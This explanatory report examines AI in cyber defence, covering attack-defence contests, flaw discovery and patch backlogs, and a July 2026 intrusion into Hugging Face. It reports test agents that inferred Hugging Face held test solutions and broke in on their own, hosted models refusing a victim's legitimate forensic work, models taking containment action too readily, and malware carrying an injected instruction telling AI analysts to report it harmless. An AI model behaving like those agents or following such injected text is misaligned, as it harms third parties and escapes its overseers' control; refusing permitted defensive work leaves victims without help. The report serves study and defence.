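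The result changes because patching often coincided with downtime. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost points for downtime. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, including those for remote login. Patching was not the only cause, since 7 of the 21 teams that patched nothing also had downtime. Still, the agents were much better at fixing a flaw than at fixing it without breaking something else, which is the problem Chismon describes. In eight of the eleven matches with a winner, neither team captured any of the hidden data, and the team that kept its services running better won.

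Balassone and colleagues interpret their results as near-parity between attack and defence when defenders had to patch a flaw and keep services up, but the sample is too small to establish that. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The 46 results are also less informative than 46 independent trials, because both teams in a match faced the same kind of machine.

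The choice of measure matters at least as much as the sample. Attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines, or 72 per cent. Only seven of those count as complete defences, because in the other 26 the defender patched nothing or suffered downtime. Some machines probably stayed safe only because the attacker missed the flaw or ran out of time. A company that cares only about keeping intruders out might be pleased with 72 per cent, but a company that also has to keep taking orders would not be, because the figure includes machines that suffered downtime.

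People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully autonomous. Alias Robotics, the lead author's company, makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and researchers cannot simply repeat the matches with a newer one because Hack The Box closed the contest in June 2025.

Such a contest would leave out much of what makes a company hard to defend, even if it used current models. The defending agents knew an attack was coming, had only one machine to protect and could change anything without asking. Calder's analyst has to spot an intruder among harmless alerts from sixty servers and then get permission to disconnect one. A mistake by the analyst also loses Calder orders, whereas the agents' mistakes lost them only points in the contest.

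The contest also took away some of the defenders' advantages, since they had no time to redesign a network or set traps before the attack began. But the short matches limited the attackers too, and only one attacking agent gained full control of its target. Someone attacking a company may have weeks to do it, and can choose a night when nobody is monitoring the network.

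## Finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them

AI has so far helped defenders most visibly in the race to remove flaws before attackers exploit them. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its own products by the end of November 2026, 4.7 times the figure for 2025. But customers still have to install the fixes, and in the latest data they were taking longer to do so than a year earlier.

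### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Calder's booking software and reports it privately to the maker. The maker's programmers confirm the flaw, write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else. The maker then releases the patch and a public notice listing the versions that have the flaw. Calder has to work out whether it runs one of those versions, test the patch and install it on every affected server. By convention, researchers withhold the details for 90 days, or for about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This gives customers time to update.

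AI can now find flaws, and often draft fixes, in hours or less. People still confirm most findings, decide whether to accept a fix, and choose when to interrupt a working system to install it.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because the patch and its notice reveal the flaw to people who had not found it themselves. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain that this information used to have too little detail for most attackers to use, so many attacks began only after someone published a working demonstration. AI is removing that delay. One of the two researchers used a 2024 version of Claude and public information to exploit several serious flaws within hours.

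Open-source projects have even less time, because they often prepare their fixes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn clues in these unreleased fixes into working exploits. Keeping a flaw secret until the release therefore protects users less than it did, so projects need to release fixes faster.

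A patch can also draw attention to related flaws. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software. Within days, Chinese state attackers were exploiting a related flaw that Microsoft had not fixed.

### When more searching helps attackers

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws, so we need to know which side gains when both search more. Using mathematical models of conflict, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that, for attacks that use undiscovered flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

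A simple calculation shows why. Take a program with 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a* and defenders find each one with probability *d*, independently of each other. Defenders fix whatever they find. The expected number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have not fixed is

*100 · a · (1 − d)*

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers find ten and defenders miss nine of those on average, leaving nine that attackers can use. If each side finds half, attackers can use 25. If each finds 90 per cent, attackers can again use only nine, because defenders have fixed most of the flaws attackers find. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

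Attackers may need only one of these nine flaws to break in. If so, both sides would have to find more than 99 per cent of the flaws before there was an even chance that attackers had none left.

The calculation also assumes that every machine gets every fix. If only a share *s* of machines install each one, the number of usable flaws on an average machine is 100 · *a* · (1 − *d* · *s*). The results look very different when *s* is one half:

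| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every machine installs every fix | Usable flaws if half of machines install each fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, the number never falls. When both sides search equally, it starts to fall only after each side finds a share of 1/(2*s*) of the flaws, and that share reaches 100 per cent when half of machines install each fix. Below that rate of installation, more searching by both sides always leaves the average machine worse off, and getting fixes installed on more machines helps defenders more than finding more flaws can.

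Defenders' discoveries protect organisations that install the fixes, but machines that never get updates are even worse off once attackers learn from patches. If each side finds 10 per cent of 100 flaws, attackers can use the ten they found on such a machine. If they also learn of every flaw that defenders fix, they can use 19, because nine of the defenders' ten were new to them.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, but if both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same ones. In the extreme case, defenders find everything that attackers find, and if they fix it first, attackers have nothing to use against an up-to-date machine. This is a strong argument for giving defenders a head start. But the overlap hardly helps where only half of machines install each fix. If each side finds 90 per cent of flaws, attackers would still have 45 usable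 flaws on an average machine, compared with 49.5 if the two sides searched independently. Defenders would also miss any flaws the shared model can't find, which an attacker with a different model might exploit.

The other assumption, that the number of flaws is fixed, does not hold in practice because programmers keep adding code and, as Murphy and Stone note, even fixes can introduce new flaws. Defenders can still keep the number low, but only if they keep searching. Suppose the program starts with 100 flaws and gains 20 a year, while defenders find and fix 90 per cent of its flaws each year. Twelve flaws remain after the first year, and the number then settles at a little over two. If AI-written code tripled the number of new flaws, it would settle at nearly seven.

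The model also treats all flaws as equally useful, although some attacks need several flaws at once and many flaws are of little use. It is better at showing the direction of change than at predicting the number of break-ins.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so nobody can measure what share of them AI finds. The AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting flaws and counting how many the contestants found. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest with a health research agency from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had about 143 hours to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

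DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of the planted flaws were found in the competition's final and 68 per cent were patched, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives lower figures for the final, 77 and 61 per cent. These match DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which counted 54 flaws found and 43 patched out of 70, but the organisers later established that they had planted only 63.

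These figures combine the work of all seven teams, so a single system would have done worse. The teams patched 80 per cent of the flaws they found, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Each successful task cost about $152.

The rules made the work easier than it would be in practice. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers based most of the planted flaws on old ones and gave the systems test programs as a starting point. The organisers also penalised mistakes lightly. A team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only 6 per cent of its score for that challenge, whereas a programmer who gets as many false reports as real ones soon stops reading them.

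The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and submitted patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. They submitted no patches for the six they found in C programs, though much of the internet's basic software is written in C. The contest used models from 2025 or earlier, so AI can probably find and fix more flaws now. The contest could not test whether programmers would accept the patches or customers would install them.

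### Project Glasswing

The largest public test under real conditions is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 after deciding not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The project gave about fifty organisations access to the model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic reported that, within a month, they had found more than ten thousand that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before.

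Anthropic also searched more than a thousand open-source projects itself. These are the only Glasswing results that outsiders can follow in any detail, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of them:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
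| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers, the programmers who look after open-source projects, often as volunteers, had patched 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported to them. But much of the delay came before flaws were reported, and Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". The security firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says it is still holding many confirmed ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

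Patching is faster when an organisation fixes its own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to persuade outside volunteers or coordinate disclosure. The AI Cyber Challenge removed the same obstacles, which may be why its average was 45 minutes, compared with the two weeks that Anthropic reported for a serious open-source flaw.

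The security firm VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of the project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings, and only 15 new ones between early September and early November. Over the same period, Anthropic's headline count rose from 421 patches to 629. Anthropic identifies the affected project in the ledger only after the disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the two sets of figures, concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading.

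By Anthropic's own count, Claude found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws while maintainers produced those 208 patches. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to fix everything already reported to them, although some of the reports will not need a patch.

It is harder to say how many of the findings matter. The security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed, but they focused on the ones that looked most serious, so the rate may be lower among the rest. A finding can also be real without being worth fixing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck audit, found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers put only 51.3 per cent of them in those categories.

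The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were even less impressed. They had published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. The service leaves the checking to maintainers, so each rejected report took up a maintainer's time. Other projects may have more serious flaws left to find, because curl is unusually well examined.

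VulnCheck also argues that the danger has been exaggerated, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the number would be low if the flaws were useless to attackers, but also if the project had achieved its purpose of fixing flaws before attackers use them.

The ledger listed two duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November. If most of these are flaws that other people found first, as VulnCheck suspects, then independent searchers often find the same flaws. That would be good news where fixes arrive quickly, but it would also mean that attackers may find the flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue.

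### More patches than people can handle

Other software makers have also found far more flaws. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that Microsoft fixed about 900 in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase.

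So far, attackers do not seem to have benefited. KBY Technologies found that Microsoft had marked 21 of its 2026 flaws as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. As a share of all its published flaws, this fell from about 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Attackers had apparently not found, or not needed, most of the additional flaws. However, Microsoft's labels may miss exploitation that begins later, which is the kind that would catch customers who are slow to update.

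The number of flaws also overstates the work for customers, because Calder can fix hundreds of them by installing one Windows update. But a larger update can break more things, and a company with software from dozens of makers has many such updates to install.

Volunteers have felt the pressure most. From 17 September to 6 October, the group that registers security flaws for many JavaScript projects stopped all security work so that its members could rest, after curl's maintainers took a similar break. No emergency came up, and Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the group still published a record 34 flaws that September. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, some programmes that pay for reports of flaws have closed because their backlogs outgrew their capacity. If AI keeps multiplying reports without reducing the work of checking them, some projects may stop accepting reports,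 and the flaws those reports would have revealed will stay unfixed.

Money and staff can relieve some of this. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. By October, Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). That is nearly two-thirds as many as maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November, which suggests that paid programmers can take over a useful share of the work.

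### How long fixes wait to be installed

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes the best-known yearly study of data breaches. Its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the study's 19 years, exploiting a flaw was the most common way into a network, ahead of using stolen login details, and accounted for 31 per cent of breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

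Organisations had meanwhile become slower to install patches. According to Verizon figures summarised by Hive Security (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already known to be exploiting rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of such flaws that organisations had fully patched fell from 38 per cent to 26 per cent. The 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching, so the typical delay across all of them is probably longer.

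Verizon's researchers attribute this mainly to organisations falling behind on patches, rather than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before. The data end before Mythos Preview and Microsoft's thousand-flaw months, so organisations were already falling behind when the number of patches rose sharply.

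There is no equally good recent figure for how quickly attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw. In 2025 the NCSC estimated that it took days, and both the SharePoint attacks and Murphy and Stone's experience fit that. Faster exploitation increases exposure proportionally more for organisations that patch quickly. If attackers need five days after a patch comes out to produce an exploit, an organisation that installs the patch after 43 days is exposed for 38 days, and one that installs it after a week is exposed for two. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the slow organisation's exposure rises by about a tenth, to 42 days, while the prompt one's triples to six.

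If the slow organisation patched in 14 days instead of 43, however, its exposure would fall from 42 days to 13, even against the faster attackers. Most organisations can therefore gain far more by patching sooner than they have lost through AI speeding up exploits.

Some organisations already have to patch within days. In November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to patch two exploited flaws in an email security product. It allowed nearly three weeks for an exploited Microsoft Outlook flaw that a researcher had found with Claude. Organisations can also act before a patch is ready. After a researcher published more than thirty serious flaws in N-central, a tool for managing computers remotely, its maker took its own hosted systems offline and told customers to switch off their servers. Greig reports that outsiders were already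 scanning for vulnerable systems, but the maker knew of no successful break-in. Switching off worked, at least initially, but it left customers unable to use the software.

### Organisations that patch late or never

Large technology companies can hire people to search their code and can install fixes within hours. Murphy and Stone argue that debates about the offence-defence balance are mostly about companies like these. They worry more about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. A British government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used a second check besides a password for logins.

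Such neglect could once be a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce and picked the most lucrative targets, so most badly defended companies never suffered a serious attack. AI can make less lucrative targets worth attacking. If an attack on Calder has a 5 per cent chance of producing a $40,000 ransom, it is worth $2,000 on average. A criminal would not spend $5,000 on skilled labour for that, but might well spend $200 on an AI agent. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people attack and to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of prison.

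This argument dates from August 2025, before there was much evidence either way. It became more plausible after AI agents helped one attacker compromise at least fifteen Argentine healthcare organisations. But no one has yet shown that attackers in general have started targeting companies they used to ignore.

Two older cases, both from 2017, show the damage late patching can do. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The American credit agency Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but overlooked one old web application. Attackers broke in through it two months later and stole the records of about 148 million people. Being better at finding flaws would have made no difference in either case, because the patches already existed.

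Murphy and Stone think AI could also keep an up-to-date list of an organisation's machines and software, which would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. It could help a security team rule out flaws that don't affect its systems, for example because the organisation never uses the faulty feature. But every company's network is different, so each would have to pay to connect such a system and keep it running, and organisations that already neglect security are the least likely to do so.

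Some organisations cannot patch promptly. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, operators of ordinary web servers could update quickly. But many other products, including industrial equipment, contained the same faulty code, and their owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to prepare an update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Murphy and Stone propose five changes for organisations. One senior person should have authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, put them ahead of other business. Organisations should check a supplier's security record before buying from it. They should measure how long patches take to reach every affected machine, and set a target for critical ones. Those that write their own software should have AI review it, starting with whatever is open to the internet. Every organisation should keep a complete list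 of its systems.

The measurement and the list seem the most useful for the second race because they deal directly with installation, and neither needs advanced AI. Calder would learn from them that it takes a month to install a critical patch, and which server it missed. AI code review would do little for a haulier that buys all its software.

But voluntary advice has a poor record. Years before the Equifax breach, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and list its systems, and it had not finished doing either. Murphy and Stone therefore want governments to change the incentives. They would let people sue a company that loses their data if it failed to meet a minimum standard set in law. They also want governments to subsidise security checks for small organisations, or carry them out directly, and to fund research into tools that speed up patching.

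A right to sue would make companies bear some of the harm they now pass on to customers, but it would work best against large ones. A small company may not know the law exists, or may have too little money to be worth suing. The right would also cover only stolen data, not a ransomware attack that stopped Calder's lorries without exposing anyone's records. Murphy and Stone accept this limit, but expect companies forced to protect data to become more secure in general.

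Companies like Calder may find it more realistic to let suppliers install patches than to get better at doing it themselves. Murphy and Stone point out that when a supplier runs the software on its own servers, it can patch every customer's copy. If Calder's booking system had worked that way, the twelve-day-old patch would probably have been in place before the intruder arrived. But a single break-in at the supplier can then expose all its customers.

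## AI that detects and responds to intrusions

Organisations that patch late or never depend on noticing intruders and shutting them out in time. AI can already do much of the reading this requires. When AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used AI to spot and reconstruct the attack. But the agents had been inside for about two and a half days before the company cut them off. Tests also suggest that AI models given the power to disconnect machines do so too readily.

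### Five levels of authority

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses for AI: making systems harder to break into, detecting and investigating threats, and responding automatically. Inside a network, the AI's jobs range from reading documents to shutting down machines, and its mistakes do more harm the more authority it has.

Summarising threat reports is the least risky job. Security firms and government agencies publish far more warnings than Calder Freight's analyst can read, and a model can pick out the few that concern software Calder runs. If it leaves one out, the analyst may miss a threat, but the mistake changes nothing on the network.

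Sorting alerts gives the model more influence. It reads each alert alongside related records and decides which ones an analyst should see first. The analyst may never open an alert ranked at the bottom of the list, so a mistake can hide a break-in. The model also has to run day and night. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, Microsoft charges $4 an hour for each unit of its Security Copilot, or about $35,000 a year for one unit running continuously, although its most expensive office subscriptions include some use.

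Once someone has confirmed a break-in, AI can go through the logs to work out which machines and accounts the intruder used. If the model overlooks one, containment will be incomplete.

AI can also recommend an action, such as isolating the booking server and locking two accounts, and leave a person to approve it. This protects Calder from a rash decision, but Calder still needs an hour to find a manager on a Sunday morning. An analyst who has seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row may also start approving them without checking.

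At the highest level of autonomy, the AI acts alone and people review its actions afterwards. Fixed rules also work without human approval, but they respond only to alerts that somebody chose in advance. An AI system can respond to a combination of evidence that nobody foresaw. This makes it useful against intruders who look like ordinary staff, but it also makes its mistakes harder to predict.

An organisation can choose different levels for different actions. Calder could let AI lock an employee's account but only recommend changes to a server. The NCSC and international partners advise organisations to start small and use AI agents only for low-risk tasks, according to New Business's summary of their guidance.

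### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's internal systems and taken several sets of login credentials. The company did not know who was behind the agents or which model they used.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had been running on its own models. It had been testing how well the models could hack, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and, without human direction, broke in to get them.

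| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | First recorded action in the campaign, outside Hugging Face's network |
| Saturday 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's internal systems and control several groups of machines by 22:43 UTC |
| Monday 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access; last recorded action at 14:14 UTC |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| Sunday 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and starts investigating |
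| Monday 20 | The two companies link their investigations |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

An early response, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model. Outside investigators later corroborated much of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days. Hugging Face also had its own records, and had published its account before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

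### What AI did for the defenders

Hugging Face was using a language model to sort its security data before the attack. The company credits this system with finding the intrusion by connecting signals that looked minor on their own. It disclosed the intrusion on a Thursday and wrote that it had detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, the day the agents lost their access.

Hugging Face's later account is less flattering. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack but that nothing raised the alert to the severity it deserved. Tech Trenches reports that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. The summaries disagree about whether the software connected the signals in time, but agree that the warning did not reach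 a person when it should have. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents' many failures made them harder to follow. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions, according to extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most achieved nothing, and the few that mattered were hidden among them. Early probes fell below the threshold at which staff would have investigated, according to Rob T. Lee, a former head of research at the training organisation SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident.

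AI was most clearly useful in the investigation. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the whole log to establish the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from false trails. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The claim is plausible because a person who spent one minute on each of 17,600 actions would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The work also required more than a keyword search, because the intruder had disguised much of its data. A simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually found.

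However, this fast analysis came too late to shorten the intrusion much. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from some of the agents' own logs, which it recovered only while it was forcing the agents out. The company learned from the analysis what to repair and which credentials to replace.

Even with AI, the company could not be sure it had recognised everything the agents left behind. Lee writes that it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because stray code from OpenAI's test looked just like the hidden tools of a real attacker. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee worked on, lists the AI reconstruction among the measures that worked, along with mass replacement of credentials and rebuilding from clean copies, neither of which needs AI.

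### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial models that run on their developers' servers. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

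Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. It now advises other defenders to test such a model before they need one.

The refusals slowed the investigation, though Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the delay. They also put the victim at a disadvantage, because the intruder's models had their refusals turned down while the victim's had theirs fully on. Hugging Face added that this was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. An attacker could pose as an investigator and ask the same questions, so a model that always agreed to help would help attackers too.

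Hugging Face could recover quickly because its business is hosting AI models, so it had the hardware and engineers to set up a replacement during an emergency. Calder has neither. If a haulier's security supplier relied on a model that refused, the haulier would have to wait for the supplier to find another.

### Whether the defence kept pace

The defence lost on speed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked out from the companies' accounts that the agents went from first running code inside Hugging Face to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They then had that control for another 39 and a half hours before their last recorded action. If an alert had reached it, even a team as slow as Calder's, which took 115 minutes, could have stopped these agents on Saturday, long before they had control.

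The intrusion is therefore poor evidence that people are too slow to fight AI. The agents worked quickly, with 44 per cent of their recorded actions on the Saturday, but most of the defenders' delay came from waiting for somebody to look. The intrusion also illustrates why MalwareTech doubts that faster AI triage helps when the later steps stay slow.

Hugging Face did better on damage, though partly through luck. The agents reached their target, five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests. They also read some records of searches on the site and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users rely on. But the agents had enough access to do much worse, as a ransomware gang would have done. One of the company's engineers told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive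 command to its cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation.

Other organisations may well have done worse. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged related activity in its own research systems on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. It realised that its own agents were the intruder only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they were already cancelled. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had compromised a real organisation, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed.

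### What tests show about AI defenders

One successful investigation does not show how often AI defenders are right. There are fewer public tests for defence than for attack, and they measure quite different skills.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform. They worked on a copy with no real data. The models found serious faults that nobody had known about, including a combination of five steps that would have let an ordinary researcher reach colleagues' data. One model found that combination for less than £150, and all the AI use cost under £1,000.

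Limiting the time people spent was harder. Asking a model to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most warnings of serious problems. But many of those problems were minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which, so this was the most labour-intensive of the three methods AISI tried. Having an agent attack the system, or having a security researcher direct a model step by step, took more preparation but gave clearer results, probably because a working attack shows that a flaw can be exploited.

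The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, which were identical to those on its live system. A basic commercial product raised no security alerts about the autonomous agent's actions. A more advanced one detected some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other accounts. The NCSC has been somewhat more optimistic, at least about older models. Tech Trenches reports that the NCSC thinks models released before March 2026 usually set off obvious alerts, and that defenders with strong monitoring and the ability to respond would probably catch them.

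Simbian, a company that sells AI for security teams, tested whether models could find evidence of attacks in data recorded during real ones. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 46 per cent of the evidence on average across types of attacker behaviour. Every model missed some types entirely. Williams does not give the pass mark, which Simbian chose, so the word "fail" means little, but 46 per cent is low for a system that would have to work without an analyst.

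Simbian has an interest in that result. Its chief executive says the company reaches 95 per cent accuracy at customers' sites by surrounding models with its own software, but that figure comes from different data and may measure something else. The general claim that supporting software matters is more credible. When the security firm Semgrep used one model to look for flaws in code with three different set-ups, the cost of finding each real flaw ranged from 62 cents to $72.55, according to Tech Trenches. Models have also improved a great deal since Simbian's test in April 2026.

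The models in Simbian's test differed in cost as well as accuracy. Opus 4.6 found three times as many pieces of evidence as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at about 100 times the cost, so each piece cost roughly 33 times as much. Tech Trenches describes a study, *Beyond Success Rate*, in which models did better at hacking challenges when they had more computing power, but did not improve in the same way at investigating attacks, where success depended more on choosing the right records and tools. If that holds for newer models, attackers can buy better results more easily than defenders can.

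### Models that act too soon

The most worrying results concern AI that can act against an intrusion. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four frontier models in charge of 40 simulated incidents each. The models could investigate or contain the threat, and some of the evidence included text planted to mislead them. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every incident, with a false-positive rate of 82.5 per cent. It acted at the fourth step, before it had enough evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step on average, acted in 62.5 per cent of incidents and had a false-positive rate of 45 per cent.

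Sonnet's false-positive rate is much lower than GPT-5.2's, but this may be mostly because Sonnet acted less often. If the rates are shares of all 40 incidents, GPT-5.2 wrongly contained something in 33 of them and Sonnet in 18. Sonnet acted in only 25 incidents, so it would have made a wrong containment in 72 per cent of the incidents where it acted.

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. Barnes concludes that they could detect attacks but lacked restraint. At Calder, such a system might have isolated the booking server within minutes of the break-in, but also isolated three healthy servers. The models are now old, and the planted text made the test harder than many real incidents would be, though attackers do try to mislead defensive AI. In 2025, the security firm Check Point found malware containing an instruction for any AI examining it to report it as harmless. Neither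 of the two models Check Point tried followed the instruction.

Even a much more accurate model can produce mostly false alarms, because real intrusions are so rare. Suppose Calder gets 10,000 alerts a year and five of them are real. Its AI recognises four of the five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

*real alerts flagged = 4*

*harmless alerts flagged = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

Only about one flagged alert in 26 is real, although the AI correctly classifies 99 per cent of harmless alerts. Whether it should act alone depends on what it would shut down. By the earlier thresholds, at least about one flagged alert in 500 must be real for a laptop, and one in eleven for an important server. The AI is therefore accurate enough to act alone on laptops but not on the server. To qualify for the server, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.4 per cent of harmless alerts.

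A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to judge whether a defensive AI is ready. Calder would need to know the false-alarm rate on its own network, but vendors' averages come from other networks.

### Five criteria for automating an action

The NCSC's framework for such decisions covers the action as well as the AI. Martin reports that, under the framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. If those words have their ordinary meanings, isolating one laptop differs sharply on these criteria from changing a company-wide rule in a firewall, the system that decides which connections a network allows.

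| Criterion | Question it raises | Isolating one laptop | Changing a company-wide firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people and systems does the action affect? | One employee | Every office and server, and perhaps customers |
| Impact | How much harm would a mistake do? | A few hours' lost work | Orders, email or remote access could stop |
| Criticality | How much does the business depend on what it affects? | Usually little | Heavily |
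| Predictability | Does anyone know beforehand what the action will do? | Yes, it is the same each time | Only partly, since few companies know all their own connections |
| Reversibility | How fully and quickly can someone undo it? | Within minutes | The rule, quickly; the lost orders, perhaps never |

Calder could reasonably let an AI isolate laptops by itself but have a person approve firewall changes. But the risk of either action depends on the circumstances. If the laptop belongs to the only dispatcher on duty, isolating it might stop the lorries. A firewall rule that blocks a single outside address and expires after fifteen minutes is much less risky than one that closes a whole category of connections.

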